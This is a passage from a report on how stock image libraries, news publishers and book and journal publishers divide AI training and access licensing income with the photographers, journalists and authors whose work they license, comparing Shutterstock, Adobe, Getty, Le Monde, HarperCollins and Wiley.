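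Contributors' ordinary royalties are falling too. Shutterstock's revenue from ordinary content licensing fell by $95m over the same nine months. If contributors get 20 percent of that revenue on average, they lost about $19m in royalties. The fund paid them at most $18.6m from datasets in that time, less than the year before, so it is too small to make up for the loss. Shutterstock blames the fall in ordinary sales on difficulty attracting new customers, though image generators may be part of the reason.

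At the end of June 2026 Shutterstock owed contributors $98.3m in royalties of all kinds, up from $94.2m in December, although its revenue had fallen. It does not disclose how much of that comes from the fund.

### Adobe's yearly bonus

Adobe owns the Adobe Stock library and uses it to train Firefly, its family of image and video generators, then sells access to Firefly. Adobe is therefore both the intermediary and the AI developer. Except for video it has bought from creators by the minute, it signs no contract that sets a price for the training material, so there is no deal value from which to calculate a creators' share.

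Adobe pays contributors a Firefly Contributor bonus, the fourth of which it paid on September 17, 2026. In a Q&A updated the day before, Adobe described the bonus as "paid at Adobe's discretion" and said it depends on the contributor's photos, videos, illustrations and other assets that Adobe considered for training between June 3, 2025 and June 2, 2026, and on the number of licences those assets sold in the same period. Adobe does not disclose the total amount, how many people share it or how it weighs assets against sales, and it will not discuss future bonuses.

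Adobe also doesn't make clear which images count. It refers to content it "considered" for training and, elsewhere on the same page, to content it "used". These could be quite different, since Adobe (2024) has said Firefly does not train on everything contributors submit. A contributor who receives nothing can't tell whether Adobe didn't use their images or used them but paid no bonus because the images hadn't sold.

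Adobe holds that the terms contributors have already accepted allow it to train Firefly, and that the bonus is extra. On that view, it could stop paying the bonus next year without breaking any promise. It offers no opt-out, so contributors who object to training have to leave Adobe Stock, and leaving does not remove their work from models Adobe has already trained. Jia and colleagues coded Adobe's arrangement as revenue sharing, but it is closer to a discretionary payment, because Adobe decides the size of the bonus without reference to any stated revenue.

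Few contributors have publicly reported what they received. One person replying to Adobe's *Announcing the 2025 Firefly bonus for Contributors* (2025) wrote that they had received $4.88. A "Community Expert" on Adobe's forum said that Adobe pays nothing if the bonus comes to less than $1. These are contributors' own accounts, and one payment can't show what is typical, but Adobe's payout rules suggest that $4.88 isn't unusually low. Contributors normally need a balance of $25 to withdraw money, but Adobe lowers the minimum to $1 for three months for anyone who received a bonus. It would have little reason to do this if most bonuses were more than $25.

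The bonus also covers AI-generated images that contributors upload, including images made with Firefly. Someone can therefore generate pictures with Firefly, sell them through Adobe Stock and collect part of a bonus that Adobe created for people whose work trained Firefly. If Adobe sets aside a fixed sum each year, any money paid for those images reduces what photographers and illustrators receive. In 2023, by contrast, Shutterstock barred contributors from adding AI-generated content to its core library.

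Basing the bonus on sales probably rewards better pictures, since customers chose to buy them. It also means a contributor can't raise their bonus much by uploading thousands of images that nobody licenses. Contributors may still try to inflate their sales, and Adobe warns that it may cancel the bonus and close the account of anyone who does.

The drawback is that customers can now use Firefly instead of buying a picture. If Firefly becomes good at generating the office scenes a photographer specialises in, the photographer sells fewer of them, and both the royalties and the bonus shrink. The contributors whose work Firefly imitates best could end up with the smallest bonuses.

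### Getty's generator and its outside licences

Getty Images owns the Getty and iStock libraries and the free photo site Unsplash, and works with more than 600,000 creators. In September 2023 it launched an image generator, developed with the chip company Nvidia, and promised to compensate contributors for any of their content in the training set. A Getty executive told AIwire (2025) that contributors get a recurring percentage of what the generator earns instead of a one-time fee. Getty has not published the percentage, but said at launch that it would divide the money partly by the number of files and partly by each contributor's ordinary licensing revenue.

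Alex (2024), a travel photographer who blogs about selling stock pictures, complained in November 2024 that Getty had still not paid anything or announced when it would, while Shutterstock, Adobe Stock and the video library Pond5 were paying regularly. A reader later commented that the money had come, that it was "just pennies", and that contributors had to download a report file and search it to find the amount. This is one anonymous comment, but Getty has published no figures that contradict it.

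Paying contributors a percentage of revenue can protect them in a way that Adobe's formula does not. If customers generate pictures with Getty's tool instead of buying them, the tool's revenue rises and so does the contributors' pool. But the protection depends on the size of the percentage, and it doesn't help photographers who lose sales to another company's generator.

Payments from Getty's current generator are also harder to trace. Getty's summary of the generator's training data, which the European Union's AI Act requires and Getty updated in July 2026, lists a model from the startup Bria as the generator's foundation. Bria trained that model on 479 million images licensed from Getty and other suppliers. Bria presumably has to be paid for the model, and the other suppliers for their images. Getty has not disclosed whether its contributors receive a percentage of the generator's whole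 income or only of what is left after those costs.

Getty also sells to outside companies, and it signed two multi-year agreements at the end of 2025. On the earnings call, transcribed in AllMind AI's *Q4 2025 Getty Images Holdings Inc Earnings Call*, chief executive Craig Peters said one gives "a major social platform" the right to display Getty's pictures and the other lets "a large AI company" use Getty's data and creative content. He did not name either buyer.

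Together the two deals are worth about $65m, according to MarketBeat, and Getty counted about $40m of that as revenue in the last quarter of 2025. According to AllMind AI's *Getty Images (GETY) Q4 2025 Earnings Transcript*, Getty expected about $15m more in 2026, which leaves about $10m for later years. Not all of the $65m is for training data. StockStory reports that Getty's chief financial officer said the deals were not pure data licensing, and Getty has not given the value of each deal.

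Peters also said that Getty does not license its editorial content (pictures of news, sport and celebrities) for AI training, though he conceded that other people's datasets may contain some of it without Getty's consent. Editorial photographers should therefore earn nothing from training licences, but they could earn something from the social platform's deal, which covers editorial as well as creative pictures.

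Getty has not disclosed how it divides the money from either deal among contributors. If it passed on 20 percent, the rate Shutterstock publishes, the pool would be $13m. Split equally among its 600,000 creators, that would be about $22 each, spread over several years. Getty would not split it equally, and some contributors with large collections may have received much more. The income is also irregular, as it is at Shutterstock. Peters reported that revenue from AI data licensing was down in the quarter before these deals, according to AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 Getty Images Holdings Inc Earnings Call*.

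### Comparing the three

| | Shutterstock | Adobe Stock | Getty Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 20 percent of dataset revenue, on average | At Adobe's discretion | Undisclosed percentage of the generator's revenue; undisclosed for outside deals |
| Formula | Volume of content and metadata in each dataset | Assets considered for training, and licences they sold | For the generator, number of files and ordinary licensing revenue |
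| What contributors can see | Total payment | Total bonus | Total payment, in a report file |
| Ways out | Opt-out for future datasets | No opt-out | Exclusive contract with a three-year initial term |

Shutterstock is the only one of the three with a published rate, so its contributors know what rate they can hold it to, even if they can't check the resulting payments. Its data licensing is also the easiest to refuse, because a photographer can turn it off and still sell pictures as usual.

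Refusing Adobe means giving up the income from Adobe Stock. Leaving Getty takes longer, because its standard contract does not let contributors license accepted images or similar ones through anyone else until the agreement ends. This comes from Getty's own undated summary, and the terms may have changed. An exclusive contract gives contributors less to bargain with, since a photographer who dislikes Getty's AI payments can't put the same pictures on Shutterstock to see whether it pays better.

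### Why payment by volume favours large, ordinary portfolios

Under Shutterstock's rule, a picture of an apple on a white background earns as much as an aerial photograph that took a week to get. At one cent per image, a studio photographer with 10,000 pictures of household objects would get $100, while a wildlife photographer with 200 pictures from several expeditions would get $2, though the wildlife photographer may have spent far more on each picture.

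Under this rule, payment also doesn't depend on how much each picture adds to a model. The ten-thousandth picture of an apple probably adds very little, while a picture of a rare animal may show something that hardly appears in the rest of the training data. Payment by Shapley value would reflect this, because near-duplicates add little whatever order the pictures are added in, but even approximating the values could cost more than the pool is worth.

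Payment by volume also gives contributors a reason to upload as much as they can. Shutterstock made this easier in June 2023, when it began accepting content for datasets that it would not sell in its ordinary marketplace. Whether the extra images reduce other contributors' income depends on how the buyer pays. If the buyer pays a few cents per image, each extra image brings in its own money and other contributors lose nothing. If the buyer pays a flat $10m for access to the whole library, doubling the number of images halves the payment for each, so contributors who did not upload more would lose half their income from the deal. If everyone doubled their uploads, they would all earn the same as before for more work.

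Paying by volume still has some justification. Shutterstock's buyers include developers of self-driving cars, visual search and product-sorting tools, which need many pictures of ordinary streets and shoes. For these buyers, an unremarkable picture with accurate keywords may be worth as much as a beautiful one. Shutterstock also leaves its premium collections, Offset and Select, out of datasets, so volume payment does not apply to its most expensive work. An image that goes into five datasets counts five times, so payment partly reflects what buyers want.

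Adobe's and Getty's formulas give more money to contributors whose pictures sell. This solves the problem of the 10,000 apples, unless the apples sell well. But sales reflect a picture's worth to designers and advertisers, which is a loose guide to its worth for training. A sharp but badly composed photograph of an unusual tool might be useful for training a model and never sell.

### How the companies defend their payments

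All three can point out that they pay contributors something, unlike developers who copied pictures from the open web, and that they sell or use only content they have the right to license. This also matters to their customers. Shutterstock (2023) published a survey of its corporate customers in which more than 60 percent of respondents said that a guarantee of safe commercial use was the most important consideration in choosing an AI platform. Paying contributors gives a library both their goodwill and a selling point, and the selling point may be worth more to it than the payments cost.

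Shutterstock also said that only about 1 percent of its contributors had opted out, and that the fund had already paid hundreds of thousands of artists and would pay millions more. The low opt-out rate is some evidence that most contributors don't object strongly, or at least prefer a small payment to none. But it is weak evidence of consent, because the setting was on by default, many contributors have probably not looked at their accounts in years, and opting out could not recover images that Shutterstock had already sold. The proportion who agree when a library asks first would be better evidence, but none of the three has published that figure.

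The large number of people paid also makes the average payment small. If Kneschke's $4.24m went to 200,000 contributors, the fewest that "hundreds of thousands" can mean, each received $21 on average. Extending the fund to millions of people would leave each with less unless revenue grew as fast as the number of contributors. Revenue has fallen so far in 2026.

### The failed merger of Getty and Shutterstock

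Getty and Shutterstock agreed to a $3.7bn merger in January 2025. Shutterstock's shareholders approved it that June, and the US Department of Justice finished its review in February 2026 without imposing conditions, according to Getty Images (2026). The last obstacle was Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which provisionally found that the merger might harm competition in the British market for editorial pictures, but would not in the worldwide market for stock content.

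The authority wanted the companies to sell Shutterstock's editorial agencies, Rex Features, Backgrid and Splash News. Shutterstock (2026) put its editorial business's worldwide revenue at $32.7m in 2025, about 3 percent of the company's total. *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger* (Ray, 2026) reported on June 30 that Getty's board had nevertheless voted unanimously against the sale. Getty ended the merger agreement in early July, and the two remain separate companies.

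A merged Getty and Shutterstock might have got better prices from AI developers, since it would have controlled two of the largest licensed picture libraries. It would also have had less need to share the gain with photographers, because those unhappy with its terms would have had one fewer large library to move to. The companies had not announced whether they would pay contributors for training at Shutterstock's published rate or Getty's undisclosed one.

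Shutterstock lost $155.9m in the second quarter of 2026 and $197.8m in the third, mostly from writing down the value of businesses it had bought, and it aims to cut its operating costs by another $60m a year. It promises contributors 20 percent on its help page, but it set that rate itself, and its finances give it a reason to reconsider.

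## News publishers and the journalists who write for them

Unlike Shutterstock photographers, who can look up the rate the company promises, reporters at American newspapers usually have no set rate, because the publisher owns their articles and owes them nothing extra for licensing the work. Yet news is the largest part of the licensing market, with 48 of the 91 public deals that Media and the Machine had logged by June 2026.

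### The main deals

| Publisher and developer | Date | Payment | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | December 2023 | One-off fee for training, plus a larger yearly fee with a variable part | Training, and answers in ChatGPT |
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250m over five years, partly in credits | Current and archived articles |
| *New York Times* and Amazon | May 2025 | $20m to $25m a year | Training, and summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa |
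| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50m a year for three years | Content for Meta's AI products |
| Reach and Amazon | 2026 | By usage | Content for the Nova model and Alexa |
| LVMH's newspapers and OpenAI | November 2026 | Undisclosed | Summaries, extracts and links in ChatGPT |
| Condé Nast and Meta | November 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) gives the terms for Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express* in Britain. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the price of the *New York Times* deal in July 2025. Axel Springer, which owns *Bild*, *Politico* and *Business Insider*, has not published the price of its deal, though press reports at the time put it in the tens of millions of euros.

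News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, the London *Times* and the *New York Post*, has the largest known income from these deals. OpenAI and Meta together pay it up to $100m a year, a little over 1 percent of the roughly $8.5bn in revenue it reported for the year to June 2025. Rob Kelly, whose log now lists 99 deals, thinks revenue is the wrong comparison because supplying existing articles costs almost nothing, so nearly all of the fee is profit. He told The Media Copilot that the OpenAI money alone could exceed what most of News Corp's publications earn. The $100m is about 7 percent of the roughly $1.4bn that News Corp made before interest, tax and depreciation.

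The income is that profitable partly because, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas recorded, News Corp's journalists get none of it. Passing on a quarter of it, as *Le Monde* does, would cost the company up to $25m a year.

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and has since licensed content to Amazon from the newspaper, its cooking site and its sports title, The Athletic. The Amazon deal is worth about 1 percent of the Times Company's 2024 revenue. Kelly thinks the *Times* sued so quickly because it already knew from an earlier $100m deal with Google how much its content could sell for.

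Davies reported on November 30 that Roger Lynch, then chief executive of Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and the *New Yorker*, had mentioned a deal with Meta at an internal meeting attended by about 5,000 people. Condé Nast had not announced the deal, and its price is still not public. Meta's other publishing partners have disclosed little more. People Inc. told investors that Meta and Apple News had contributed significantly to the $52.7m of "licensing and other" revenue it earned in the third quarter of 2026, but did not give a figure for either. Journalists who wanted a percentage of the money from such a deal would first have to find out how much the deal was worth.

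Google's arrangements are even harder to count. When it announced its first AI deals with publishers in December 2025, it presented them as extensions of existing partnerships rather than as licences. Most of those partnerships are part of Google News Showcase, which pays publishers to supply news panels. A union contract that promises reporters a share of "AI licensing revenue" might not cover this money.

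### From selling the archive to selling the news

The shift in Kelly's log from training towards live access seems likely to continue. In June he projected 34 deals for live access or attribution in 2026, compared with 18 in 2025. *Le Monde*'s three contracts show the same shift. Its March 2024 contract with OpenAI covers both training and answers. Its May 2025 contract with Perplexity covers answers only, and its December 2025 contract with Meta lets Meta's assistant use the newspaper's articles in real time, with links.

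The distinction between training and live access is not entirely clear. Davies describes Meta's deals of December 2025 as a way to incorporate publishers' content into its Llama model, which sounds like training. Brooker (2026), in *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive*, describes the same deals as live access. Kelly doesn't think training is finished, because people keep recording more of the world for models to learn from.

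The change from archive fees to access licences affects who could be paid. An archive fee is a single payment for the work of everyone who ever wrote for the paper, including people who left decades ago. A publisher that wanted to share it fairly would have to trace them and decide what a court report from 1994 was worth. An access licence pays every year for what the current newsroom produces. Those journalists are already on the payroll, so the publisher could easily add their share to their wages.

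A yearly bonus for current staff excludes journalists who have left. A reporter who retired in 2023 after 20 years would get nothing, even though their articles helped to train the models. Recurring income is also less certain than a one-off payment for the archive, because the developer can decline to renew the deal. Amazon's payments to Reach depend on usage, so they could fall in any month when people ask Alexa about the news less often.

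None of the agreements described below pays journalists according to how often the developer's product draws on their articles, though a usage record would in principle let a publisher do so. One good reason not to is that people ask chatbots for football results every day, so payment by use could reward match reports more than a six-month investigation into a hospital, which may answer very few questions after its first week.

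### What staff and freelancers can claim

British law, much like US law, gives the copyright in staff articles to the employer unless the contract provides otherwise. A staff reporter in either country can't sell the article to an AI developer or block its sale, and has no legal claim to part of the price.

Unions can still bargain for a share of the licensing revenue, but American unions have made little progress. According to Nieman Lab's *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists*, newsroom staff in the United States get none of it, and most of their unions have never seen the terms of their employers' deals.

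Freelancers start from a better legal position than staff reporters because they own what they write until they sign it away. A writer who sold a magazine only the right to publish an article first can still license it for training. But many contracts transfer all rights to the publisher, which leaves the freelancer in no better position than a staff reporter, and without a salary. Others leave the copyright with the writer but allow the publisher to sublicense the article. In that case, whether the writer gets paid depends on whether the contract includes a share of the sublicensing income.

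American freelancers have been through a similar dispute. In the 1990s, publishers sold their archives to electronic databases, including articles by freelancers whose agreements did not mention electronic use. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court held that this infringed the freelancers' copyright. The *Times* then said it would remove about 115,000 articles from the databases, and publishers routinely demanded electronic rights in writing, often for no extra fee.

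A publisher may have no right to license a freelancer's article from 1990 to OpenAI, but it probably can license one from 2010. Writers of the older articles have a real claim, but it is hard to pursue. They would need to find out that their article was delivered, and they would have to register the copyright before suing. A publisher can also avoid the problem by leaving such work out. Le Monde says its OpenAI deal excludes photographs and copy supplied by news agencies. This respects the rights of the photographers and agencies, but it also means they earn nothing from the deal.

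### Le Monde's 25 percent

*Le Monde* is the clearest case of a newspaper sharing AI licensing revenue with its journalists. It pays staff journalists 25 percent of its revenue from OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta as a yearly bonus. Nieman Lab reports that the total is not capped.

The legal basis is a French law on neighbouring rights, which belong to someone other than the author and exist alongside the author's copyright. Record companies, for example, have long had one in their recordings. A 2019 European Union directive created a neighbouring right for press publishers, and France adopted it the same year and extended it to news agencies. Publishers and agencies can use it to charge online services that reuse their articles. According to Journal du Net's *Le Parlement adopte définitivement une loi sur les droits voisins* (2026), this includes the extracts that a search engine shows next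 to its links.

French publishers must pass an "appropriate and equitable" share of this income to journalists and other authors. The law does not set the size of the share, so each publisher negotiates it with the unions. If the talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a special commission. American journalists have no such legal claim to a share.

The right lasts two years from the January after publication, so it suits an access licence, which mostly covers recent articles, much better than training on an archive that goes back to 1944. Lawmakers wrote it with search engines and social networks in mind, and publishers had to argue that it covers chatbots. *Le Monde* insisted on this in its talks with OpenAI and said it hoped to set a precedent.

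*Le Monde*'s 2024 statement was worded more narrowly than the arrangement Brooker describes. The newspaper said that OpenAI's payments included a share of neighbouring rights, and that an appropriate and equitable portion "of these rights" would go to the newsroom. On that wording, the journalists' percentage applied to only part of the money, and management could have reduced that part by classing more of the fee as payment for something else. By April 2026 the newspaper was sharing a quarter of revenue from the deals, which leaves less room to do this if the accounts count the whole fee as revenue.

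Louis Dreyfus, *Le Monde*'s chief executive, presents the bonus as management's choice: "We have decided to share with the newsroom part of this revenue". Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute it to union leverage. Management chose to sign the deals, but once it treated part of the money as neighbouring rights, the law required it to share some of that part and to settle the amount with the unions. Dreyfus could have held out for giving the newsroom much less than a quarter, as other French managements have.

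*Le Monde* has not disclosed what its AI deals pay or what any journalist has received. The newspaper's own turnover is a little over €150m. As a rough guess, if each of the three developers paid 1 percent of that a year, about the share of revenue that Amazon pays the *New York Times*, the total would be €4.5m and the journalists' quarter about €1.1m. Divided equally among a newsroom of 570, that is nearly €2,000 each. If only one deal paid that much, each journalist would get about €660.

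Some of what *Le Monde* gains from the deals lies outside the pool. OpenAI gives the paper's teams access to technology. Dreyfus also says that readers who see the paper's articles in ChatGPT subscribe at 20 times the rate of those who see them on Facebook and 50 times the rate of those on Google Discover. He gave no subscriber numbers, so the total could be large or small. These subscriptions count as ordinary revenue, so the journalists do not receive a quarter of it.

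Kelly expects OpenAI to settle with the *New York Times* by selling the paper's subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT's answers. A publisher paid this way might earn more than it would from a flat fee but still have little licensing income to share with its journalists.

It is also unclear whether the bonus extends to staff outside France. *Le Monde*'s Los Angeles office employs five people on French contracts and nearly 20 journalists on American ones, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-based Le Monde Employees Strike For The Second Time In Two Months* (2026). The journalists on American contracts, who went on strike for a day in September and again in November 2026, object that colleagues in the office who do similar work get twice as much vacation. Neither side has said publicly whether the AI bonus also differs. American law would not require *Le Monde* to pay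 it.

### Other French agreements

Nieman Lab found that some French publishers had agreed to share AI revenue with their journalists, as either a percentage or a fixed sum of several hundred euros a year. The best-documented agreements, however, cover neighbouring rights in general, and that money has so far come mostly from Google and Meta for search results and social media. These agreements still show how the same law works in less favourable conditions than *Le Monde*'s.

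Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French national news agency, signed a sharing agreement in 2022 that gave its journalists €275 a year. It expired at the end of 2024. The journalists' union SNJ-CGT wrote in *Droits voisins* (2025) that management wanted to cut the payment and had given the unions a few days to accept a one-year extension. In February 2026 the money did not appear on payslips, and management gave no explanation, according to SNJ-CGT (2026). This is only the union's account, but it shows the risk of depending on an agreement that expires. The fixed €275 also would not have risen because of AFP's licence with the French AI developer Mistral.

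Publihebdos, a publisher of local weeklies, agreed in November 2025 to give journalists 22.5 percent of its neighbouring rights income. The two unions that signed did not represent a majority, so they asked for a staff vote to approve the agreement. According to documents from the Ministère de la Culture, the payment would not depend on rank. Part-time and short-contract staff would be paid in proportion to their hours, and freelancers in proportion to their pay. French law presumes that freelance journalists are employees of the press companies they work for, which is why such agreements cover them.

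Elsewhere the unions have struggled to get talks started. In 2025 the Syndicat national des journalistes (SNJ), another journalists' union, took the publisher Elo Presse to the commission, complaining that management had not disclosed what it received and had offered a draft that covered only Google's money and only the arrears from October 2019 to the end of 2022. Three unions at the public broadcaster France Télévisions turned to the commission in November 2024, and it ruled more than a year later (Commission droits d'auteur droits voisins, *Décision n° 2026/01*, 2026).

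Many professional journalists had not received a single euro from the right seven years after it came into force, the journalists' union SNJ told AFP in November 2026 (Blick, *La France adopte une loi pour que Google et Meta paient*, 2026). The union blamed publishers, while publishers blame the platforms, which have fought the right in court and withheld the data needed to price it. Both complaints can be true, because some publishers may have received little to share, while others may have received more and can choose not to disclose it.

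France has changed the law to deal with the secrecy. Parliament passed the bill on November 19, 2026, and it appeared in the official journal on November 27, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Droits voisins* (2026). Arcom, the media regulator, can order platforms to hand over the information that publishers need, and can fine those that refuse up to 1 percent of their worldwide turnover. Platforms may not make a publisher's articles less visible during negotiations.

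For journalists, the important change is that publishers must disclose payments too. *Amendement n° AC20* (Balanant, 2025) would require publishers and agencies to tell the unions in the talks how much the online services had paid. *Droits voisins de la presse* (Bernes, 2026), a statement by the collecting society LaScam, confirms that the final French law extends the transparency duty to journalists negotiating their share. American newsroom unions have no equivalent right.

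The law does not seem to set the size of the share. One amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, would have guaranteed journalists at least 25 percent, but it probably did not survive, since the SNJ called the bill "remarkably empty" for journalists. Germany's law under the same directive gives authors at least a third of publishers' income from the right. But these percentages apply only to income from neighbouring rights, and an AI developer's fee for training on old articles may well fall outside them.

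The next test is at LVMH, the luxury group that owns *Le Parisien*, *Les Echos* and 15 other media outlets with nearly 700 journalists between them. Its media division signed a deal with OpenAI on November 16, 2026. AFP's report, published by Blick as *Les médias de LVMH signent un accord avec OpenAI* (2026), mentions links in ChatGPT and a version of the software for staff, but no price or share for journalists. Under the new law, the journalists' unions should be able to ask what part of the price counts as neighbouring rights, and how much that part is.

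### Whether the money pays for newsrooms

Publishers that share none of their licence income with journalists can argue that it benefits them anyway by paying their wages. *Le Monde*'s accounts give this argument some force. Its newsroom costs about €81m a year, or €142,000 per person, and its digital subscriptions brought in €72m in 2025. It wants subscriptions to cover the whole cost by 2027. Until then, other income has to cover the gap of about €9m.

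If *Le Monde* receives €4.5m a year, which is a guess, the three-quarters it keeps would pay for about 24 journalists, and the quarter it shares would pay for another eight. A journalist who feared for their job might reasonably prefer the eight posts to a €2,000 bonus. But the bonus is certain to reach the journalists, while money in the general funds may pay for reporters, printing, debt or dividends, and nobody outside the company can tell which.

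Layoffs at publishers with deals make the argument harder to accept without evidence. *Business Insider* cut 21 percent of its staff in May 2025, about 18 months after its owner, Axel Springer, signed with OpenAI. People Inc. cut 226 jobs in late 2025, although it had contracts with OpenAI and Microsoft. The *Washington Post*, which made a deal with OpenAI in April 2025, laid off around a third of its staff the following February.

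None of this shows that the deals caused the cuts. Publishers without AI money were cutting too, and the *Los Angeles Times* lost more than a fifth of its newsroom in January 2024. The sums are also too small to have prevented layoffs on this scale. If each of the 226 jobs cut at People Inc. cost $120,000 a year, together they cost about $27m a year, well above the minimum of $16m a year that OpenAI pays the company. Without the licence, the company might have cut more.

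A more likely common cause is the loss of readers. *Business Insider*'s management told staff that the company had to be able to survive sharp falls in traffic outside its control. Part of the decline comes from AI answers, which give readers the news without their visiting the site. Licensing deals used to protect publishers a little. Brookings found that publishers with direct licences at first got many more clicks from AI products than those without, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last quarter of 2025, when click-through rates from AI systems fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

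For these publishers, licence fees partly replace advertising and subscription income that the buyers' own products help to take away. The fees may well save some jobs, but only what remains after subtracting the income from lost readers counts as extra money for journalism. Comparing staffing at publishers with and without deals would not show how many jobs the fees save, because AI developers mostly sign with large, well-known titles that were already better able to keep their staff.

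### Publishers with no deal

Most news publishers, including nearly all local papers, have sold nothing directly to an AI developer. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are in the worst position. The largest can pay lawyers and the smallest mainly want chatbots to mention them, but mid-sized publishers can't afford to sue and would gain little from a mention.

In France, *Le Monde* was the only newspaper with an OpenAI licence until LVMH signed. *Le Figaro* has a licence with Perplexity. By contrast, the company that negotiates neighbouring rights for much of the French press represents 920 publications and more than 60 agencies. Dreyfus says he worries about the shortage of French deals because a market in which only *Le Monde* can afford to hire would be bad for *Le Monde* too.

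Other publishers have no deal because they have chosen to sue. They include nine regional newspapers owned by the hedge fund Alden Global Capital, which are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and a body that acts for Danish media. CNN has sued Perplexity but licenses its reporting to Meta. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* sued OpenAI, then settled in 2026 by signing a commercial agreement. Publishers that can't afford to sue depend on collective schemes like the one Yahoo joined, or on new laws.

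## Book and journal publishers and their authors

Book authors are in a stronger position than staff reporters because most of them keep their copyright, so a publisher that wants to license a book for AI training may need the author's permission. Academics often sign away more of their rights, and for journal articles they usually sign away nearly all of them. HarperCollins, a general publisher, asked its authors for permission for each title and offered them a fixed sum. Taylor & Francis and Wiley, which publish mainly for universities and professionals, licensed content in bulk under existing contracts.

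### The HarperCollins offer

In November 2024 HarperCollins, a News Corp company, began asking authors to let an AI developer train on their older non-fiction books. It would not name the developer. Bloomberg identified it as Microsoft, and Alice Robb, who covered the story for Bloomberg, had received the offer for her own book, *Why We Dream*, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books*. HarperCollins was the first of the five largest American trade publishers, which sell to general readers, to make such a deal.

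Under HarperCollins's AI licensing deal, the developer pays $5,000 a title for a three-year licence, split equally between the author and the publisher. Books are included only if their authors opt in. HarperCollins confirmed the deal but not the price. The figures still look reliable, because several people involved confirmed them to Publishers Weekly (*Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal*, 2024), and Fortune (2024) reported that AFP had seen a letter offering $2,500 a book for up to three years.

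The $2,500 does not count against the author's advance, the money a publisher pays up front and recovers from royalties, so authors whose books never earned back their advance also receive it. At a typical paperback royalty of 7.5 percent on an $18 book, an author would have to sell about 1,850 copies to earn as much, which could take many years for an old title. An author with an agent would normally pay a 15 percent commission and keep $2,125.

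The licence also places four conditions on the developer, according to the Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024). The model may not output more than 200 consecutive words of a book, or more than 5 percent of the book's text in one user session. The developer must forbid its commercial customers from trying to infringe the books' copyright, and must watch for attempts. It must not scrape pirate sites on an agreed list, and it must deal promptly with any breach it learns of.

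The society asked how the output limit would stop someone from collecting a book in small pieces over many sessions. At five percent per session, 20 sessions would be enough in principle, but only if the model had memorised the whole text, which is unlikely for most books.

When the three years end, the developer must renew the licence or stop using the books for training, fine-tuning and testing. It does not seem to have to withdraw models already trained on them.

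### How authors responded

The offer became public when the writer Daniel Kibblesmith posted the email he had received about *Santa's Husband*, a fictional picture book. The Bookseller's *HarperCollins signs contract with tech company to use limited number of titles* reported that he called the offer "abominable" and declined it. BGR's *HarperCollins Asks Authors To License Their Books To Train AI Models* reported that the price was not negotiable.

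Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, told Publishers Weekly that most of his authors were uneasy, partly because they did not know who the buyer was. He was also sceptical of the three-year term, since nobody can untrain a model when the term ends. But he was glad that HarperCollins was trying to earn money from AI. Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, the largest American writers' organisation, pointed out that some authors have ten titles with HarperCollins and would receive $25,000.

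HarperCollins's chief executive, Brian Murray, said in a 2025 podcast interview that "the vast majority of authors that we have spoken with" had opted in to the offer, Publishers Lunch reported. He gave no number, and his wording leaves out authors who never replied. HarperCollins had written to thousands of authors, according to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*. If the deal covered 3,000 books, their authors received $7.5m in total and HarperCollins received the same amount.

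The payment is worth more to some writers than the reaction on social media suggested. The offer went to more than 150 Australian authors, and the Australian Society of Authors put the average Australian author's income at A$18,200 a year. The author's one-off US$2,500 was then about A$3,850, or roughly a fifth of that annual income. The full US$5,000 is also more than the roughly US$3,100 a title from Anthropic's US$1.5bn settlement over pirated books (Veltman, 2026, *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*).

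In December 2024, Murray would not rule out further deals but added "or there could be lawsuits", according to Publishers Weekly's *HarperCollins CEO Brian Murray on Hot Print Book Sales* (2024). By September 2026, book publishers had filed about ten suits against AI companies, and authors had filed at least 15, according to Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026).

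### Academic publishers

Taylor & Francis, owned by the British company Informa, signed a deal with Microsoft in 2024 for more than $10m up front plus recurring payments. Academics protested that July when they learned the publisher had sold access to their research. Informa then revealed a second, unnamed AI partner and expected tens of millions of dollars from such deals, according to The Bookseller's *Wiley and Oxford University Press confirm AI partnerships*.

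As far as the Authors Guild knew, Taylor & Francis had not approached the authors first. The publisher said authors would receive royalties in line with their contracts. It has not disclosed the royalty rate or how much any author has received.

Wiley's chief executive, Matthew Kissner, told investors that the company's AI revenue was $23m in the year to April 2024, $40m in the following year and $49m in the year to April 2026 (*FQ4 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). The last figure is about 3 percent of Wiley's total revenue. *Research and AI Momentum, Record Margins and Cash Flow Growth* (2026), Wiley's results announcement, reports total AI revenue to date of more than $110m.

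Wiley did not ask its authors either, and they cannot opt out. According to The Bookseller's *Wiley set to earn $44m from AI rights deals*, Wiley argued that offering a choice for each licence would support AI developers' claim that licensing "is not scalable". Developers do argue that they cannot get permission from millions of authors, but HarperCollins wrote to thousands at once and Cambridge University Press wrote to 20,000, so publishers clearly can ask.

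According to The Bookseller's *Wiley launches AI tool for authors as new partnership is announced*, Josh Jarrett, who runs Wiley's AI licensing, said that existing contracts generally cover different forms of licensing and that Wiley pays royalties on them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas nevertheless list Wiley's researchers among the creators who received nothing. Both accounts could be right, because book authors normally have a royalty clause and journal authors normally don't. Researchers give a journal the copyright or an exclusive licence in exchange for publication, which helps them get jobs and grants. Wiley could therefore pay every royalty its contracts require and still pay most of these researchers nothing.

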